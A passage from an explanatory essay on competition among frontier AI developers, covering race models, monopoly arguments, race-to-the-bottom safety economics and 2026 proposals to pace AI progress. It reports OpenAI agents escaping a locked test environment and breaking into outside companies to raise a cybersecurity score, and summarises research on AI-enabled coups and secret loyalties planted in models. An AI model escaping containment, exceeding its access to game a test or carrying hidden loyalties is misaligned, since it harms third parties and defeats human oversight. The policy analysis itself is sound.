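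Experiments give little support to the theory that leaders pull away. Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race on people, in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wider gaps did not bring the race closer to monopoly. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found the highest average effort among players who were tied. People in a laboratory may, however, behave differently from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

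Vickers also studied a series of races in which the winner of each one takes the technological lead. Who wins the next race depends on how hard the firms compete on price. The table gives invented profits for two markets:

| Competition in the market | Profits if the follower wins the next race | Profits if the leader wins again |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | Follower 10, old leader 0 | Leader 40, follower 0 |
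| Softer competition | Follower 35, old leader 30 | Leader 50, follower 5 |

In the price war, the leader will pay up to 40 to win again and the follower only 10, so the leader wins, a pattern Vickers called increasing dominance. With softer competition, the leader would gain 20 by winning again (50 rather than 30) and the follower would gain 30 (35 rather than 5), so the follower overtakes the leader, a pattern he called action-reaction.

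A price war may therefore be a poor sign that a market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to a price war. However, the result depends on the loser earning almost nothing, and a developer whose model is second best overall but best at some valuable task would be in the softer market.

### When AI does the research

In the models described so far, people do the research. Recursive self-improvement would change that, because a better AI system would speed up the next round of research. A lead would then produce more research as well as more sales.

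The effect is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that AI does all of a developer's research, and let its ability be the amount of research it can do in a month, starting at 1. The first doubling takes 12 months. If the next doubling requires the same amount of research, it takes only six months, because the AI now works twice as fast. The one after that takes three. After t months, ability is

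A(t) = 24/(24 − t).

A follower on exactly the same path, but six months behind, falls further and further back in ability:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

The follower has done nothing wrong, and its delay is still six months in every row. But six months covers more progress as the pace rises, so the same delay leaves it with a model that is much further behind. (The formula gives infinite ability at 24 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the process down before then.)

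Whether the leader pulls away depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If each doubling of ability needs twice as much research as the one before, the AI's faster research only offsets the extra work. Ability then keeps doubling every 12 months, and a leader six months ahead stays 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If each doubling needs three times as much research, progress slows and the leader's advantage shrinks. A limited supply of chips could also slow progress, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and an AI that thinks twice as fast does not get twice as many chips.

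The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the leader sells access to its best model, the follower can use that model for its own research. Distillation, published papers and employees who change jobs would also shorten the delay. The leader could keep its best model private, but it would lose the revenue that pays for chips. If it could keep that model private and still earn enough to pay for chips, perhaps by selling its second-best model, it might increase its lead in months as well as in ability. The condition is the same as in the extended yard-sale model, with the leader's faster research in place of the bonus and leaks in place of redistribution.

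The process may have begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and can see its internal research, but tests of AI systems on research tasks have given mixed results. He worries that the systems will improve faster than people can learn to control them. Faster progress does not by itself show that one company is pulling away. Amodei describes the same change across the industry, so followers may be speeding up too.

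### Power outside the market

A large enough lead might let a company do more than raise its prices. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its owner dominate the world. Bostrom argued that whether anyone gained one would depend largely on the speed of the transition to superhuman AI. The first project would probably finish before another had begun if the transition took days or weeks, but several projects would probably go through it together if it took decades. A transition lasting months or a few years could go either way. The 24-month example falls in this range, so a delay of six months might or might not be too long.

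Having the best AI would not be enough to dominate the world. The AI would have to obey its owner, and the owner would have to turn the AI's ability into weapons, money or influence before others reacted. Factories take time to build even when the designs are excellent. Governments could seize the company's data centres or cut off their power, and countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that lead to take control of the Soviet Union. Someone who expects a decisive advantage from AI has to explain how AI would overcome such obstacles, perhaps by defeating an opponent's defences or by acting before anyone noticed.

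A smaller lead might be enough to take over one country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

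Even dictators now depend on other people, as Davidson and colleagues point out in a summary of the report. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out orders, and either group can refuse. Similarly, a company executive who wants to break the law may need help from engineers and accountants, any of whom might resign or tell the police. If AI systems did these jobs, rulers and executives could act without these people, removing a check on their power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the example of an army of automated drones that follows unlawful orders, which trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

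Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Institutions could build AI workforces that are loyal only to the person in charge. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty during development that later users would find hard to detect. If that system helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. And a few people at an AI company or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were strong enough to attempt a coup.

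Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. These routes depend to different degrees on a lead in the AI race. A private group would probably need AI well ahead of the government's to build an army without being stopped. An elected leader already has an army and a police force, and might need only a capable system that obeyed orders, even if several companies sold equally good ones. Power could also concentrate without a coup, if growing inequality and AI-generated misinformation slowly left most people with less say in how their country was run.

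Each route requires institutions to give AI systems important jobs, with too few people left in a position to refuse, and requires the systems to obey. A drone that rejected unlawful orders would protect a democracy much as a soldier who refuses them does, as long as nobody could secretly change the drone's instructions. The plotters' opponents must also lack comparable AI, since a parliament or a rival company with equally good systems might discover the plot or help to defeat it.

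For that last reason, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most capable systems with several outside groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They also recommend firm rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties. Buying from several companies would make it harder for one developer to control a government through its software. It would do less to stop a president who wanted an obedient army, because only one supplier would have to agree to build it.

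## The view that AI markets will stay competitive

The most direct reply to the natural-monopoly argument is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Both worry about AI for reasons other than monopoly, and both also work with the Center for AI Safety, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They accept that a frontier model costs a lot to train and little to use, but they doubt that this will leave a single supplier, mainly because a follower can offer something almost as good a few months later for much less money.

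### How followers keep up

Their argument starts from the scaling laws that lead developers to spend so much. These are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's error by the same modest percentage. If C is the compute used in training, then

error ∝ C^(−a).

Suppose error is proportional to compute^(−a), with a = 0.05, which is close to early measurements for language models. A developer that uses a tenth of the leader's compute then ends up with an error only 12% higher. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute, so the leader has to spend heavily for a small advantage.

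Better training methods help the follower too. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so a competitor could build a second line a few years later for very little.

On these figures, waiting six months cuts the cost of training an equally good model by only about 40%. Most of the follower's saving has to come from accepting a slightly weaker model. Goldstein and Salib's claim that a model "just as good" is cheap to train six months later is too strong, unless the follower can also learn from the leader through distillation or published research.

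People who expect AI markets to stay competitive cite DeepSeek as their main example. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. DeepSeek did much better than the trend of costs halving every eight months, under which matching GPT-4 would still have cost about $16 million by then.

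Part of the difference may come from what DeepSeek counted. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million excludes the cost of the research DeepSeek needed to learn how to train such a cheap model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. That is a good answer for a company that only wants to reproduce V3, but one that wants to stay six months behind the leader needs new methods for every generation, and must either pay for the research or wait for someone else to publish it.

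### What followers do to prices

A follower can limit the leader's prices even if nobody switches. Suppose the leader's model is worth $10 to a customer for some task, the follower's is worth $7, and the follower charges $1. The customer would gain $6 by using the follower's model, so the leader can charge at most $4. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, which can hold down the prices of closed models without gaining any market share.

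The leader can charge much more when quality matters more. If its model were worth $57 for a difficult programming task and the follower's still only $7, the leader could charge $51. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers with little to gain from a better model will choose cheap open ones, while those with much to gain will keep paying for the best. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that free versions are so common that most users never encounter the price differences, so consumers may feel little of this competition.

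Prices have fallen. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) for its o3 model earlier in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token barely changed because they kept moving to better models.

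But a monopolist's prices might have fallen too. A later version of the study, quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the decline to competition, better hardware and models that need less computation. The last two could lower prices even without rivals, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually pass on some of the saving.

Changes in who leads are better evidence of competition. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and the most popular model usually kept its place for only a few months. OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most, because the service is designed to make switching easy. Goldstein and Salib also point to the longer history. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language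 models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

### Training costs compared with the market

Goldstein and Salib argue that whether a billion-dollar training cost is a large barrier to entry depends on how it compares with demand. They suggest that GPT-5 might have cost about $1 billion to train and that serving ChatGPT's users might cost about $5 billion a year. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. These figures are rough and come from different years, but on them OpenAI would have $8 billion left after serving costs, eight times the cost of training GPT-5.

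They also suggest that a second supplier would waste relatively little. One company would spend $6 billion to train a model and serve these customers, while two companies sharing the customers would spend $7 billion, or 17% more. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), an earlier study for the research organisation RAND, treated the computing cost of running models as less significant than that of training them. If running them now costs more, the case for a single supplier is weaker, because most of the spending grows with the number of customers, however many companies serve them.

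However, the cost of competing includes researchers, experiments and failed models as well as a single training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, but attribute this to spending on research and growth rather than to earlier models failing to recoup their costs. Yet a developer that stops investing in research soon has an outdated model, so this spending is a regular cost of staying at the frontier. Research spending may also grow with the market, as Sutton's theory of endogenous costs predicts. If it does, today's comparison between training costs and revenue won't last.

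### User data and differences between products

Goldstein and Salib think that a change in how developers train models has weakened the advantage of having many users. Until late 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training them on more text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, a model might try a mathematics problem many times while software checks each answer. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely.

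This requires good problems, reliable ways to check answers and virtual environments for the model to practise in. A developer can build all of these without any customers. Relying too much on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering.

User data could become important again for work that software cannot easily simulate or check. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. They doubt that this would favour the company with the most users, since the developer might pay people to teach its model. But building reinforcement learning environments is expensive too, and a developer with more money and engineers can build more of them. Reinforcement learning may therefore favour the richest companies instead of those with the most users.

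Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, were less optimistic about competition, although they opposed early regulation. They divided models into three groups:

| Type of model | How much more users help it improve | What limits the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as ChatGPT | A lot | Later users add less than early ones |
| Shared within an industry | Moderately | The improvements do not transfer well to other industries |
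| Personal to one user | A little | Each model needs adjusting to its own user |

Schrepel and Pentland expected that large companies would at first dominate general models. Smaller companies might later reach similar quality, but habit and reliance on a leader's other products could keep customers from switching. They expected strong competition to last longest in personal models.

Goldstein and Salib argue that differences between products could prevent the price war that natural-monopoly theorists predict. Customers may pay for several models if one is better at mathematics, another writes better code, and some people prefer a particular chatbot's personality. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of work. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took customers from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models.

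*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) notes that the same differences give each company some power over prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores but handled less than 30% of the tokens. Either the closed models are better in ways the tests don't measure, or customers have other reasons to stay. Most businesses that used several models still sent more than 90% of their work to one. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of business teams had changed providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. The market may well support several companies, but many customers are harder to win away than the rapid changes at the top suggest.

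### When market power rewards innovation

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power would be useful. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for their work on "creative destruction", the process in which new products drive out old ones. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, a successful inventor earns monopoly profits until someone invents something better. An invention that earns π a year is worth

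V = π/(r + λ),

where r is the interest rate and λ is the average number of times a year that a better invention arrives. Suppose that a new AI model earns $4 billion a year after serving costs and the interest rate is 10%. If a better model arrives every two years on average, λ is 0.5 and the invention is worth about $6.7 billion. If one arrives every six months, λ is 2 and it is worth only $1.9 billion. A developer would spend $3 billion on the invention in the first case but not in the second.

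The hope of temporary profits therefore encourages research, while the prospect of quick replacement discourages it. But competition can also push companies to innovate, as Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues explored in a 2005 paper. Suppose that two companies with equally good products each earn 40, and that one could earn 100 by getting ahead, leaving the other with nothing. Getting ahead would raise its profits by 60. If a price war cuts their profits to 5 each while they are level, the gain rises to 95. A price war has the opposite effect on a company that is already behind, because catching up would then earn it only 5 instead of 40.

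Stronger competition makes companies innovate more when they are level with their rivals and less when they are behind. The paper predicted that innovation would be highest when competition was moderate, and data on British companies showed that pattern.

Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to this "sweet spot". About four frontier developers have a chance to earn high profits from a new model, and followers soon compete those profits away, so the leaders have to innovate again. This is plausible, but neither the theory nor their essay shows how many companies would be ideal or how long a lead should last. If followers catch up too quickly, the leaders may not earn back what they spent. If a price war leaves little profit in catching up, followers need another reason to do so, such as government support or a separate business that benefits from free models.

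### The case for waiting

If AI did become a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise doing "nothing, at least for now". They object most strongly to regulating AI developers the way electricity companies are regulated. Even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, and Goldstein and Salib think the best way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that set quality standards for one approved supplier would have to choose among those bets in advance.

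They are less hostile to proposals that would add competitors, though they doubt that a public AI company could attract enough engineers when Meta was reportedly offering some of them $100 million. Government funding might also replace private investment that would have happened anyway. They would support a public project with a specific goal that private companies were unlikely to pursue. For now, they reject sharing developers' profits with users, because the companies are spending more on research than they earn.

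The White House took a similar view in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported a speech on 26 March by Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council. "Concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now," Baasch said, citing at least five frontier developers whose models overtook one another on some test every week. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* (Barnett, 2026) criticises regulators for investigating the AI market before they can identify significant harm to competition. Schrepel and Pentland's "innovation first" principle would allow restrictions on innovation only to deal with documented risks.

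Waiting is risky if a market can change quickly from competition to dominance. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that many competition officials admitted to its authors that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made companies such as Google and Amazon dominant. Those companies are now investing heavily in AI. In *The competitive battleground between foundation models*, Schrepel expects only "a couple" of models to dominate eventually, and thinks governments have a better chance of keeping a few large companies competitive than of preserving a wide variety.

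Goldstein and Salib's objections are much stronger against price regulation than against ordinary antitrust enforcement. Blocking a merger between two leading developers, or a deal that denies chips to a rival, would preserve the competition they credit for rapid progress.

### Huge revenues and thin margins

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 to show that enormous AI companies need not have market power. The global economy has grown by 10% a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, about 15 times the revenue of Walmart or Amazon today. But competition among the four, and from companies trailing them, keeps their profit margins at around 1%, similar to American grocery stores.

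Each company would then earn $100 billion a year, roughly what Apple and Google earn now. The four companies' combined profits would be less than 0.1% of the world's income. Investors in AI would have done badly, and most of the benefit would have gone to customers. Wealth might even become more equal, though Goldstein and Salib stress that this is only one possibility.

The scenario is hard to reconcile with their argument about innovation. They imagine prices that cover little more than the energy and computing needed to run the models, so the $100 billion would also have to pay for research and training. That sum would be plenty at recent costs, but not if developers needed the trillion-dollar models that Korinek and Vipra considered possible.

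The four developers would spend $39.6 trillion a year, much of it on chips, data centres and energy. If their suppliers kept 20% of that as profit, they would earn nearly $8 trillion, about 20 times the developers' profit. Goldstein and Salib recognise that a supplier with market power could capture the gains in this way.

### Chips, clouds and decisive leads

They nevertheless leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument to analyse the market for general-purpose models separately. They accept that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated, but note that companies can enter those too, as Google did by designing chips that compete with Nvidia's. The separation makes the argument clearer but limits what it can show, because even a follower with a cheap model depends on whoever controls the chips and data centres. *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) treats this kind of specialised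 infrastructure, which established companies can ration, as central. Even if models were cheap to copy, a few companies could therefore still decide who sells them widely.

Companies behind the leader also limit its power less reliably than they limit its prices. A rival six months behind gives customers an alternative to an overpriced model, but it may offer no protection against a company that uses its best model itself. If that model could find serious flaws in other organisations' software, its owner could exploit them before anyone else had an equally good system for defence. A six-month lead could matter even more if AI systems were doing AI research.

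Goldstein and Salib do not deny such dangers. They want governments to regulate AI that could help terrorists or escape human control. But they consider these risks separate from market power and think antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for them. They are also "very sympathetic" to concerns that society needs more time to reduce the risks. Anyone who shares those concerns has a reason to want slower progress, even if competition is making AI better and cheaper.

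## The view that competition itself is the danger

Goldstein and Salib want several developers to keep overtaking one another because that drives progress. Many safety researchers fear the same race, because rivals afraid of falling behind may all be less careful than any of them would be alone. If so, a new competitor could both lower prices and raise the risk of disaster.

### A race that rewards carelessness

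Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

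c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

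Suppose that µ and e are both 1, that two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and that neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win has a 50% chance of ending well, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

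With five teams, the same small cut still gains 0.005. But each team now wins only 20% of the time, so the extra danger costs it just 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Every team therefore cuts its safety, and they all keep cutting until they reach 0.2, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002. The risk of disaster is now 80%. The general formula for n teams is

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More rivals make each team less careful because it will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

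Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

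Less enmity between teams makes every case safer, but the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. When enmity (e) is 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The race is therefore most dangerous when the top two teams are close, which is also when customers have the best alternatives.

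Adding teams can lower the risk. Suppose µ is 5 (so skill matters much more than haste), e is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages depend heavily on the values chosen for µ and e, and are not forecasts. If e is 0.2 instead of 1, the risk with five teams that know nothing about capabilities falls from 80% to zero. It falls much less if the teams know more, to 54% when each knows its own capability and 39% when everyone's is public. In all three cases, competition is less dangerous when developers care less about beating one another or gain less speed by skimping on precautions. The model also has a single finish line, and no customers, courts or regulators to punish a careless team before it gets there.

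### Safety as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

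They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know. Many of the people an AI system could harm never bought it, so they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. The threat of lawsuits is also limited, because a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage.

Without enough outside pressure, developers face a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In this example, the numbers are one company's profits, and its rival faces the same choice:

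| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

Each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. So both cut corners and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful.

Now suppose that a regulator fines careless companies 3, which reduces the bottom row to 9 and 1. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, a careful company expects to earn 10p and a careless one 9p + (1 − p). A careful company earns more only when p is more than one half, so a company now has a reason to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too.

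Askell and colleagues identify five things that help companies cooperate, each corresponding to a number in the original example. A company can be more confident that its rivals will be careful (a higher p), earn more when everyone is careful (the 10), lose less when it alone is careful (the 0), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (the 12), or suffer more when everyone cuts corners (the 4).

Price wars have the same structure, but they benefit customers, so antitrust law bars sellers from agreeing to end them. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, which harms people outside the industry. Askell and colleagues therefore argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. This is fairly easy to imagine for a shared safety test, but harder for an agreement on pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI improves without stopping development), because faster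 improvement is a large part of what developers compete to offer.

Cooperation may also need government oversight. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which an industry polices itself. People generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

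This argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If Goldstein and Salib are right that followers can cheaply build something almost as good a few months later, a developer loses less by waiting. But competition can be dangerous even without a final winner, because companies that must keep releasing better models to retain customers are under constant pressure, especially if the gaps between them are small.

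Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have a chance to build trust and to retaliate against anyone who breaks it. Very rapid AI progress could remove that chance. A company that expected the next few months to decide the race would have little reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By late 2025, researchers were also worried that antitrust law discouraged cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust action might deter joint safety work even when it was clearly beneficial. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

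The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The pause is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, since a leading developer stopped without waiting for its rivals. But it stopped after a public accident, and a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than staying behind.

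On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research.

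They asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the request, stressed this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The example above suggests why such means could be useful. Even with a fine, a company there would be careful only if it was more than 50% sure that its rival would be too. Reliable ways to check on the rival could give it that confidence.

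Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried about the speed of recent progress and the OpenAI breach. He wrote that a more capable group of agents with similar flaws might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

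His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer | Give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Seek agreements that each side can verify |

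Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety without the discussions creating legal problems. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

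Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading developers responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

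One would expect this from companies in a collective action problem, since each would prefer a race in which everyone slowed down, but also from companies that wanted good publicity. Only Anthropic and OpenAI promised anything specific, and having evaluators in the office does not by itself slow a company down. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know they were after regulatory capture (regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to govern) or trying to influence the election. In the example, a company that accepted his dare and was careful alone would earn nothing. But if companies slow down only when everyone else does, outsiders cannot easily tell which of them wanted to slow down.

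Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. OpenAI then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Even if American companies trusted one another, competition from China would limit how far they could slow down. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects would overtake them. That lead was six or seven months in October by Epoch AI's measure of cybersecurity skills, less than the year or two he hoped to gain. The lead may be longer in other skills, and the United States could try to lengthen it by restricting chips or distillation.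 Unless the lead is long enough, Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation sooner than the order of its steps suggests.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, reached a more drastic conclusion in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would be partly meant to show China that the offer was serious. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. The pause would give negotiators more time, but the United States would lose some of its lead if the talks failed.

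### Whether a slowdown would favour the leader

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepted that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and argued that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit the company. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Hanley and Rao were harsher, calling the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

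Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would limit only the best models and would not restrict developers that were catching up. It would therefore hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, including those with open-weight models.

Whether he is right depends on which companies the limit covers. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some test, a follower's scores 80, and both gain 10 points a month. The follower is two months behind. If a rule holds both to 5 points a month, the gap is still 20 points, but the follower needs four months instead of two to reach the leader's present level. If the rule slows only the leader, the follower catches up after four months, when both models score 120.

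Karpf's objection is therefore strong against a limit on everyone but weak against a limit on the leader alone. Amodei's September essay did not make clear which kind of limit he wanted. He proposed limits for frontier companies in general, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that pacing would hurt their business. Both could be true if the frontier companies kept their positions relative to one another while smaller companies caught up, but the leading company would then still be protected from its closest rivals.

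Limiting only the leader brings the competitors closer together, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. The limit would have to be strict enough to outweigh the incentive to cut precautions, and it would have to apply to each follower as it reached the frontier.

Karpf also doubted that the embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator without that authority might hope for a much better-paid job at the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal.

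This is a serious objection to a voluntary scheme. Amodei asked governments to make the other frontier companies admit evaluators too, and his November follow-up included embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators whenever they became inconvenient, but it would not settle who paid them or whether they hoped to work for the company.

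### One project instead of several

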